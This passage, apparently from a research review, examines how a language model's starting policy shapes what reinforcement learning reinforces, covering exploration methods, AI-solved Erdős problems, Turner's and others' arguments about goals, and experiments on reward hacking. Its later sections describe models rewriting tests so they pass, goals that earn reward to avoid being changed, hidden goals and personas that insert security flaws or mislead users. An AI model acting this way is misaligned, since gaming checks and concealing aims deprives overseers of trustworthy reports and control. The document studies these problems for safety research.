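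The reply therefore undermines the claim that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning, but not the claim that the starting policy matters. Both sides agree that an uninformative reward can amplify something from pretraining, but they disagree about what it amplifies. The results of Gandhi and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues don't depend on the benchmarks being uncontaminated for Qwen, because their main comparisons changed the earlier training of a single Llama model or used models with known pretraining data.

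Contamination also affects comparisons between reasoning models and their base models. A base model that has memorised an answer may produce it once in hundreds of attempts, which raises its pass@k without showing that it can solve the problem by reasoning. By the 60% test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the text of about 6 of the 30 problems in AIME24 but only 1 of 272 in Minerva. So the large lead that Yue and colleagues found for base models on Minerva probably isn't mainly due to recall.

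### Making a model ready for reward training

If pretraining explains why Llama gains less from reward than Qwen, further training on suitable data should narrow the gap. *OctoThinker* (2025) tested this by mid-training Llama models on more than the 8.3 million tokens Gandhi and colleagues used. In the first stage, the models steadily improved at mathematics. In a shorter second stage, separate copies trained on different mixtures of data while the learning rate gradually fell, and they developed different reasoning styles. Lowering the learning rate makes the new data more influential, so this stage can change a model's habits with fairly little compute.

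Wu, Zhang and colleagues report a substantial improvement both before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier gain could explain the later one, because a model that has simply learned more mathematics would also score higher at the end. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of two equally large sets of rewritten pages is better evidence that particular habits, and not just extra mathematical text, make a model more responsive to reward.

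## Interventions: reaching what the policy rarely samples

Developers can change what reinforcement learning finds without replacing the starting policy. They can train for longer, reward variety, start attempts closer to success, or add a search. The most informative tests of these methods use problems that the starting policy almost never solves, because on easier problems training may only make the policy more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

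### Longer runs and larger groups

Many of the training runs that researchers have compared with their base models lasted a few hundred steps. Nvidia's ProRL recipe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. The model practised mathematics, programming, science, following instructions, and puzzles from Reasoning Gym. It made 16 attempts at each prompt, and the training program discarded groups of attempts that were all right or all wrong. From time to time the program also reset the reference policy, so that the KL penalty measured distance from a more recent policy.

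Resets let the policy move much further from its starting point. In the earlier example, the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ raised a one-in-a-million success rate to about 2%. If training reaches that optimum and then makes it the new reference, the next optimum succeeds 99.8% of the time. This assumes that training finds the rare successes. After a reset, the penalty also stops pulling the policy back towards any skill it has already lost.

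The effect of longer training depended on the task. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the base model caught up with ProRL on two tasks but was still behind on three others at the largest number of attempts.

After 3,000 steps, further training brought little improvement. Liu and colleagues continued from that point in two ways, with the original 16 attempts per prompt or with 512, a method they call BroRL:

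| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per prompt | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The larger groups did better in slightly less time, but their average gain in pass@1 was only 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test items. Liu and colleagues calculate that chance would very rarely produce a difference this consistent, but their test compares two finished models, so it can't show that repeating the training would give the same result. Part of the advantage came from the hardware, which generated attempts about twice as fast in large groups. The learning rate also differed between the runs.

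A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 40% of groups of 512, but 32 groups of 16 are just as likely to include it as one group of 512. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of larger groups to their effect on unsampled responses. Raising the probability of a sampled correct response takes probability from all the others, including correct ones, and a larger group leaves fewer correct responses unsampled. In their simulation of a single choice among 128,000 options, no correct option lost probability when groups were very large. Writing a complete mathematical solution differs from this simulation because even 512 attempts leave almost every possible solution unsampled.

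These results all measure single attempts, so none of them shows that BroRL reaches new solutions. On some benchmarks neither method made consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for the harder problems.

### Rewarding variety

Training can also reward a group of attempts for containing at least one success, which optimises pass@k directly. For a problem with success probability $p$, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k = 8$, the factor is about 0.06 when $p$ is 1/2 and 7.5 when $p$ is 0.01. This shifts weight from problems the model already solves to those it seldom solves. When $p$ is one in a million, however, the ordinary gradient is so small that multiplying it by eight barely helps, and a group of eight failures still receives no reward.

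*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested the pass@k objective on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, had failed in all 128 attempts. Larger values of $k$ lowered both pass@1 and the number of problems the model could solve. The paper attributes this to the objective giving failed attempts some of the credit for a success elsewhere in the group, which weakens the signal from the few correct ones. It acknowledges that the objective can preserve variety on problems the model sometimes solves.

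They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The model solved about as many hard problems as with ordinary training, but its token choices became increasingly random until training broke down. More random wording doesn't necessarily lead to a different mathematical approach.

A more selective bonus rewards unusual final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) first compared how many training questions a model solved at least once during ordinary reward training with how many the base model solved in the same number of attempts. Reward training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. The trained model also produced fewer different answers than the base model on questions it had never solved, even though those questions had given it no reward gradient. The loss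 of variety must therefore have spread from the solved questions through shared parameters.

The base model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so Song and colleagues could count them. When the model has given an answer $N$ times, the bonus for giving it again is $1/\sqrt{N}$. The update changes only the reasoning before the answer, because otherwise the model could get the bonus by writing odd answers after the same reasoning. This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently raise test scores. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, for example, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times.

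The version with the constant raised the best pass@1 by 1.0 to 2.5 points over GRPO in all four combinations of model and training set. Pass@32 rose by up to 1.5 points in three of them and fell by 2.6 points in the fourth. A different penalty, for repeating an answer within a group, usually kept more variety at the end of training.

Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 996 questions it had failed in all 512 attempts. Both methods solved more of these during training than GRPO did, but no method meaningfully improved the model's test scores. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, since a model that keeps trying new answers will sometimes reach the right one without valid reasoning.

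Two responses can reach different answers by nearly the same reasoning, or the same answer by different routes. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore measure novelty inside the network. They average the model's internal activity over each response to get a vector $h_i$, and give the response the bonus

$$b_i = h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

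where the sum covers all responses in the group and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose that seven of eight responses have the same vector, of length 1, and the eighth has one at right angles to it. Each of the seven then gets a bonus of about 1/7, and the eighth gets about 1. A group of eight failures now produces a gradient, though it favours the unusual response and not necessarily a better one.

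Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@k below the base model's at large $k$, while the bonus preserved or raised it, with slightly worse results at low $k$. On AIME 2024, the bonus-trained model's pass@80 matched the GRPO model's pass@256. On another benchmark, the bonus-trained model's responses were less likely under the base model than the GRPO model's were, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign of new behaviour. This is weak evidence by itself, because an unusual wording of a familiar solution is also unlikely, but together with the pass@k results it suggests that the bonus did more than concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

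The starting model also determines how well this measure of novelty works. In a separate test, Tuyls and colleagues drew a large pool of responses from an untrained model and used the bonus to choose which to check. With the bonus, stronger models nearly always needed fewer checks to find a correct answer than without it, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse. Choosing from a pool reduces the number of checks, which is useful if each one needs an expert or a laboratory, but it can't find a solution the pool doesn't contain.

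### Starting partway through a solution

If a correct solution already exists, training can start partway through it. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, did this with an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one successful game and started the agent near its end. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, the program moved the start a little earlier.

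Suppose a task has ten steps, and the starting policy gets each step right with probability 0.3 and earns a reward only if all ten are right. If each attempt starts at the first step, the policy succeeds with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about once in 169,000 attempts. If each attempt starts at the last step, with the first nine already done correctly, the policy needs 3.3 attempts on average to succeed. If one success is enough to learn that step, the start can move back to the ninth, where the policy again has only one unfamiliar step to get right. Learning all ten steps this way takes about 33 attempts.

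The method still saves many attempts under less generous assumptions. If the policy gets each learned step right only 90% of the time, the ten stages take about 56 attempts. If it also needs 100 successes to learn each step, they take about 5,600, still far fewer than it would need for a single success from the beginning. Checking every step would save attempts in a similar way, but this method needs only the final reward, a demonstration, and the ability to restart the task from any point in the demonstration. Neither method makes a single very unlikely step easier.

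Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, beating the demonstration's 71,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that the researchers hadn't known would reappear after a while. So the demonstration helped the agent reach rewards without limiting it to the recorded route. But training took two weeks on 128 processors, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it. The agent's average score also fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated its previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

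POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models. It gives the model the opening of a written solution and asks it to continue. For each problem, the researchers choose the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. They train on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, and reward only what the model writes itself. These were the results on the hard training problems, without any help at test time, in percent:

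| Training problems | Pass@1, ordinary training | Pass@1, POPE | Pass@16, ordinary training | Pass@16, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

When the researchers chose the hard problems, the base model had failed all 128 attempts at each one, yet on retesting its pass@16 was 7.4%. The model could therefore solve many of these problems, but only rarely, which explains why ordinary training on them also made progress. POPE's advantage in pass@1 is small when the model trains only on hard problems and much larger when it also trains on easy ones.

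Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to ray interference, in which progress on problems that already earn rewards slows progress on the others. They reproduced the effect by adding one easy problem to training on one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one helped slightly. Practice on easy problems can therefore teach habits that help with hard ones, as in the earlier example of step-by-step work, but it can also slow learning on them.

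Practice with an opening helps the model solve the problem without one. Qu and colleagues think this happens because the model often goes back over the given steps while continuing, and so learns how to proceed from points it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then did better on problems with openings but worse on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

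Supervised training on the full written solutions worked much worse, leaving pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowering it on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. This doesn't conflict with the success of distilling another model's solutions, because human solutions are written very differently from a model's own reasoning. POPE also helped on problems outside its training set. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mix, it raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, another competition benchmark, from 60.1% to 70.4%. Qu and colleagues expect the method to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to use the opening.

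### Searching with a proof checker

A computer can recognise a correct proof for an unsolved problem even when nobody has a partial solution. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks that every step follows from the ones before. A search can drop an invalid step immediately and try another. But a valid step may not lead to a proof, so the search needs a policy to suggest promising steps, much as AlphaZero's search uses one to suggest moves in chess.

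DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, combines reinforcement learning with a search for Lean proofs. It can also train on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Suppose a policy proves the target once in a million attempts but some of its variants once in 100. The policy starts earning rewards on the variants almost immediately, and what it learns may transfer to the target through the shared parameters. Unlike POPE, this approach doesn't need a known solution, because Lean can check any proof the policy finds. But the variants have to be related to the target in the right way. In the *Manufactoria* experiments, practice on a different family of equally difficult puzzles didn't help.

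### Frontier systems and open problems

In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known problems that mathematicians had not solved. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. OpenAI announced ten more results in August. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. That figure alone doesn't give a success rate, which also depends on how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

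Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were important, difficult and still open in August. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

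With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These solutions were new to mathematics but not rare for the finished system. Its failures are harder to interpret. The system made only two to five attempts at most of the other problems, and three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. A model might also find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library didn't yet contain a deep result that the proof relied on.

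The scores soon became outdated. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. As of October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them at once by OpenAI's release. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof practically rules out a faulty argument, though somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI took most of its formal statements from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed the others.

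Even a verified proof doesn't show how likely the model was to produce it before reward training. Mathematicians may have missed an argument that a base model would produce once in 100 attempts, just as professional Go players neglected good moves for decades. To measure that likelihood, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and budget, but outsiders can't sample the base models behind these systems. The companies have also disclosed little about how they got their most impressive results.

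Access to the base model wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison, because a solution can depend on several parts of the system. Pretraining supplies mathematical knowledge, and reward training may improve how the model uses it. In Epoch AI's tests, the models also had a computer algebra system, 476,000 mathematics papers, feedback from Lean, and the ability to delegate work to copies of themselves. A base model might fail only because it can't use these tools, so the comparison would also need a version trained by imitation to use them.

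Such a comparison would cost about $1.6 million per problem. This assumes 8,192 failed attempts, enough to rule out a success rate above one in 2,700, at $200 each, roughly what Astra's solutions to problem 126 cost.

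## Arguments: can reward reinforce a goal the model never acts on?

A program can check whether a single attempt contains a valid proof, but it can't determine from that attempt which goal the model was pursuing. Goals matter because a model may pursue them in situations that its training never included. If a base model often acts on some goals and almost never on others, the starting policy may determine which goals remain after reward training, as well as which solutions training finds.

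### What counts as a goal

Here, a system's goal is the outcome its behaviour steers towards across a range of situations. The system needn't be conscious or able to describe the goal. A motive is anything inside the network that pushes behaviour towards a goal. One network can contain several motives that are active in different situations.

Suppose a program learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always the only red object. Its success fits the goal of reaching the exit and the goal of reaching red things equally well, and more attempts in similar mazes won't show which goal it learned. To find out, somebody has to test the program in a maze where the exit isn't red and a red object is somewhere else.

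*Two Notions of a Goal*, a 2025 LessWrong post, draws a related distinction between the target states an agent acts to bring about and the success metric used in its training. The two can differ. After training ends, the metric no longer changes the agent, but the agent still pursues its target states.

### The argument from reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. His reasoning, together with his later posts, suggests an argument about starting policies:

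1. An update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations by strengthening whatever in the network led to them.
2. A motive that never influenced a sampled action has produced nothing to reward, so the update doesn't strengthen it.
3. Pretraining and imitation determine which motives influence the first attempts.
4. Each update changes the attempts that follow, so motives that are active early tend to shape what training reinforces later.

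Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot picks up and bins the rubbish, its network mostly processes information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to tidy up. The robot may also know that the button causes the updates. But that knowledge didn't guide its rewarded actions, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

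Turner responds to the question of why the robot wouldn't think about reward from the beginning by asking why it wouldn't think about the colour of the walls. That is a fair answer for a robot with no particular tendency to think about either. It is weaker for a language model, because its pretraining text includes a great deal about tests, scores and rewards. The model may already consider how somebody will grade its answer before reinforcement learning starts. Turner says that he hadn't analysed how pretraining affects his argument. If pretraining makes thoughts about reward common, then by the same argument reinforcement learning could strengthen them.

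In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, also from 2022, Turner imagines using the starting policy deliberately. A robot's network first learns the concept of a diamond from images and text, then imitates people who walk towards diamonds because they want them. When reward training begins, the robot already represents diamonds and approaches them, so a small change to the network can connect the concept to the behaviour. The robot might instead learn to approach shiny objects, so the trainers swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those. Turner thinks this works only early on, because a robot that understood its training could avoid the penalties while still caring about shiny things. He presents this as a plausible story with invented details, and nobody has tested it.

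Exploration matters in these accounts because an agent's existing motives influence what it tries. Turner notes that a person can know a drug would be extremely rewarding and still never take it, so the reward never reinforces drug use. For the same reason, he recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

Even a rewarded experiment may not be repeated. A LessWrong user, peligrietzer, gives the example of taking ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience directly reinforces the decision to take it, but it also teaches the person about consequences that conflict with an established wish to study, so they may end up less inclined to do it again. This is an analogy with people, and a network would need a fairly good model of consequences before anything similar could happen.

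### What an update strengthens

The second step of the argument is too strong. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he added a correction saying this isn't true in general for policy gradients.

A small example shows why. Suppose the robot approaches the bin with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2)}},$$

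where $f_1$ is 1 when the robot sees rubbish and $f_2$ is 1 when its network predicts a reward. At the start, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the prediction has no influence on what the robot does. With both features active, the robot approaches 88% of the time. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, or about 0.12, for each weight. A rewarded approach therefore raises both weights equally, and the prediction of reward starts to influence behaviour even though it played no part in the action that earned the reward.

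If $f_2$ had been 0, its weight wouldn't have changed. So in this example, a concept has to be active during rewarded attempts for its weight to change, but it doesn't have to cause them. Turner accepts that training could connect an idle thought about reward to an action this way, though he considers it more direct for training to strengthen decisions that reward already motivates.

A deeper network gives existing motives a bigger advantage. Suppose each motive's influence passes through two trainable weights in a row, so its strength is their product. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight. A motive with both weights at 1 grows 100 times as fast as one with both at 0.1, and a motive with both at zero doesn't grow at all. Large networks have many layers and many routes between them, so they probably fall somewhere between these two examples.

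### Two motives in competition

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which weighs how well a motive earns reward against its prior weight, roughly how likely the motive was before the training. The multiplicative update described earlier is a simple way to quantify this tradeoff.

Imagine a coding model that acts on one of two motives in each attempt. With motive A, which guides 99% of attempts, it tries to write the program that the user asked for. With motive B, which guides the other 1%, it tries to pass the tests by any available means. On nine tasks in ten, both motives lead to the same working program. On the tenth, the tests are faulty, and only a trick passes them. B therefore earns 0.1 more reward per attempt on average. After $T$ updates with a step size of 1,

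$$\frac{\text{share of B}}{\text{share of A}} = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.1\,T}.$$

B overtakes A when $T = 10\ln 99$, or after about 46 updates. The table shows how the result depends on the reward gap:

| B's extra reward per attempt | B's share after 20 updates | After 46 updates | After 92 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1, but B starts at 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

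A low starting share does little to stop a motive that earns more reward from overtaking one that earns less. Even if B began at one in a billion, it would overtake A after 207 updates under the formula, though a real training run would first need about a billion attempts to sample it. At a starting share of 1%, B appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce it. From there, the plain softmax gradient would still take about 540 updates to bring B level with A.

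Repairing the tests removes the gap. As with equally rewarded answers, B then keeps its share under the multiplicative rule but can fall further behind A under the plain gradient. The starting policy therefore matters most when the reward doesn't distinguish between motives. Developers can affect the outcome by correcting the reward or by changing the base model.

The example assumes that the model picks one motive at a time from a fixed list. A real network might combine several motives in a single attempt or acquire new ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, acknowledges another important omission, the effect of reflection and deliberation. Lengthy reasoning might lead a model to adopt a goal it had never acted on before, and reward could then reinforce that goal.

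### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, describe the starting point differently. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. In their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They credit earlier writers with the general idea.

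The formal version in *The persona selection model* resembles Bayes' rule. Pretraining gives each possible Assistant a probability. Training on a response raises the probability of characters likely to give it and lowers that of characters unlikely to.

Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 1% and inserts a security flaw into half of its programs, while a careful character starts with 99% and inserts one into 1% of its programs. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the malicious character's probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters might write it 90% of the time, and the probabilities wouldn't change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful aims elsewhere, and why the effect disappears when the prompt requests such code. A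 real network won't follow these numbers exactly, but the example shows how quickly evidence can outweigh a starting preference.

The persona account conflicts with the second step of the reinforcement argument. Suppose a model takes a shortcut because it misunderstood the task, and the shortcut earns a reward. On Turner's account, the update mainly strengthens whatever led to the shortcut, but the persona account adds that it also strengthens the idea that the Assistant is someone who cheats. Reward could therefore reinforce a character the model hadn't yet played, if it had learned about such characters in pretraining.

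The policy gradient gives the same result if the model is a mixture of characters with adjustable probabilities. A rewarded attempt raises each character's score in proportion to how much more probable that character looks after the attempt than before. In the example, the malicious character's apparent probability would go from 1% to 34%, so its score would rise sharply even if the model had written the flaw by accident.

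Some behaviour of trained models fits the idea that their goals come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues began a Claude Opus 4 response with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this goal. But the opening words had already committed the model to having a secret goal, so the test shows what kind of AI the model can portray, not what it pursues in ordinary use.

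Another of their tests looked at behaviour outside the Assistant's own responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. In one version, it chose the result leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So later training had added a preference that influenced even the model's predictions of a user's words. Marks and colleagues note that this could mean the Assistant's traits had spread to other text or that the network had preferences of its own.

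### Motives assembled during training

Long training could give a model a motive that no character in its pretraining data had. Reward training can combine familiar skills into strategies that the starting policy almost never produced, and it might do the same with motives. Marks and colleagues also point out that game-playing networks have learned goal-directed behaviour starting from random parameters, with no characters to draw on.

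One of their examples shows how a new tendency could arise from characters a model can already simulate. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Trainers reward it for being well informed but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could learn to answer as Alice on most topics and as Bob on the Olympics. In the second case, the model misleads people although neither character lies. Similarly, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters is trying to do so.

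Marks and colleagues reply that reusing existing characters is usually easier than learning a new kind of agency. Most post-training consists of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly behave as the trainers want, so there is little pressure for the model to learn a new kind. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of developing a new set for each.

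The comparison makes reuse plausible for present assistants, but it doesn't show how long reuse will last. Anthropic's summary, *Persona selection model*, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems less like characters, and notes that such training already grew substantially in scale in 2025. Marks and colleagues say the account didn't become less useful that year, but they base this on their experience, not on a measurement.

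### When selection for reward can and can't decide

The two-motive calculation supports the objection to Turner that if training keeps favouring whatever earns the most reward, small differences in reward will eventually outweigh large differences in the starting policy. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing organisms that mainly care about it. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the exit or, in the earlier mazes, reaching red objects.

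This reply works when reward and the things that usually accompany it always occur together, but it weakens as training covers more kinds of task. Collecting rubbish earns nothing in a maze or a poetry exercise, whereas trying to get a high score is useful in all three. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward more consistently than any task-specific motive. But trying to do each task as intended is equally general. Training can favour pursuing reward over doing the task only if it includes cases where the two conflict, such as the faulty tests.

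The objection also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an argument by gwern, a pseudonymous writer, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that plans by predicting the reward of each action can choose one it has never tried, without any earlier reinforcement, because the predicted reward is high. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the environment, which still covers most of the language-model training discussed here.

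Some motives produce the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour afterwards. A model that understands its training might aim for high reward because it values reward, or because it wants to avoid having some other goal changed. Many different goals could give it the second reason. Suppose there are 1,000 such goals, each with a starting share of 0.01%, and each earns 0.1 more reward than an honest motive that starts at 90%. Each alone would need about 91 updates to match the honest motive's share, but together they start at 10% and overtake it after 22. Reward increases the group's total share without changing the relative shares of its members, so those still depend on the starting policy.

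This makes the reinforcement argument hard to test by watching training. If a model acts helpfully in every sampled attempt, an observer can't conclude that only a helpful motive was active. To show that reward never reinforced a certain goal, researchers need evidence about what was happening inside the network, or tests in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions.

### Does simplicity make the start irrelevant?

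If training strongly favours simple solutions, it might eventually lead every model to the same goal. "Get a high reward" is short to state and fits every task, whereas a goal inherited from a particular character may need many exceptions. The starting policy would then affect only how long training takes to reach that goal.

But how simple a goal is for a network depends on what the network already represents. Suppose each additional bit needed to specify a goal halves its starting probability. If pretraining has supplied a concept, a goal involving it might need only 20 more bits, for a starting probability of about one in a million. If the network must also build the concept, the goal might need 2,000 bits, for a probability of about one in $10^{602}$. No feasible amount of sampling would find that goal directly. Training could reach it only through intermediate stages that earned more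 reward.

Formal proofs that reinforcement learning converges to the best policy don't settle the question either. Turner notes that they rely on conditions a real agent can't meet, such as learning the value of every state, including states that involve a drug on the other side of the world. Even a simple learner can learn different policies depending on where it starts, as in the earlier example where a model settled on "1, 1" or "2, 2" under the same reward. A large network has more ways to get unstuck, so the example shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. If simplicity outweighs the starting policy, base models with different initial motives should become more alike as they continue training on the same reward.

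## Experiments: how the starting model shapes the goals reinforced

If the starting policy helps determine which goals the reward reinforces, changing the starting model should change how the trained model behaves outside its training tasks, even when the reward stays the same. Researchers have tested this mostly with reward hacking, earning the measured reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by rewriting a test so that it always passes. A model might do this because it treats passing the test as the task, because it aims for a high score regardless of what the user wants, or because it has come to act as the kind of AI that cheats.

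Some experiments make the model cheat more often in its first attempts, and others change what cheating implies about the model. Researchers can count how often a model cheats, but they have to infer its motive from how it behaves in other situations.

### A small share of cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents the number puzzle Countdown as two editable files, one containing the puzzle and the other containing the test that checks the answer. A model can solve the puzzle, change the target number to an easier one, or rewrite the test to accept anything. Training rewarded the model for passing the test, with a small additional reward for formatting. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

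Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the others supervised training on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including roughly 190 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after this training, but reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

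A behaviour that appears in about 1% of attempts is common enough for training to find and reinforce, as in the earlier example of two competing motives. On a puzzle the model can't solve, a cheating attempt may be the only one in its group to earn the reward.

The effect varied between base models, as it did with reasoning habits. Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated even after seeing the examples, and Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20%. But in a separate test with 2,000 examples, 5% of them cheating, Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80%. This test used 100 cheating examples instead of 190, so their share may matter more than their number, though the model also had far fewer honest solutions to learn from.

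The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge classed 3% as cheating for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after reward training on the puzzles. The models now cheated by writing the expected answers into their programs instead of altering the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. That is plausible, but all these tasks involve passing tests of code, so the models may have learned only that passing visible tests is what matters in programming. The clean-data comparison is strong evidence that a small change in the starting policy decided whether reward produced cheating, but it is little evidence of why the models cheated.

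Training can also make a model better at cheating without making it more inclined to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning Qwen models on some exploits made them use unfamiliar exploits more often, but only when the prompt asked them to. After similar fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often with or without such a request.

### Documents that describe cheating

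A model can also pick up a tendency to cheat from text that contains no examples of it. In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic with two sets of invented documents. One set described a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They then gave the models tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone, and told them that nobody would see their private reasoning. These are the rates for the two most capable models, in percent:

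| Model and measure | No extra documents | Claude often hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest test model, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The largest test model reasoned more about reward even when the documents made it cheat less, so the two effects are separate. Some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, so the model may have learned to reason about reward but conclude that cheating isn't the best way to get it.

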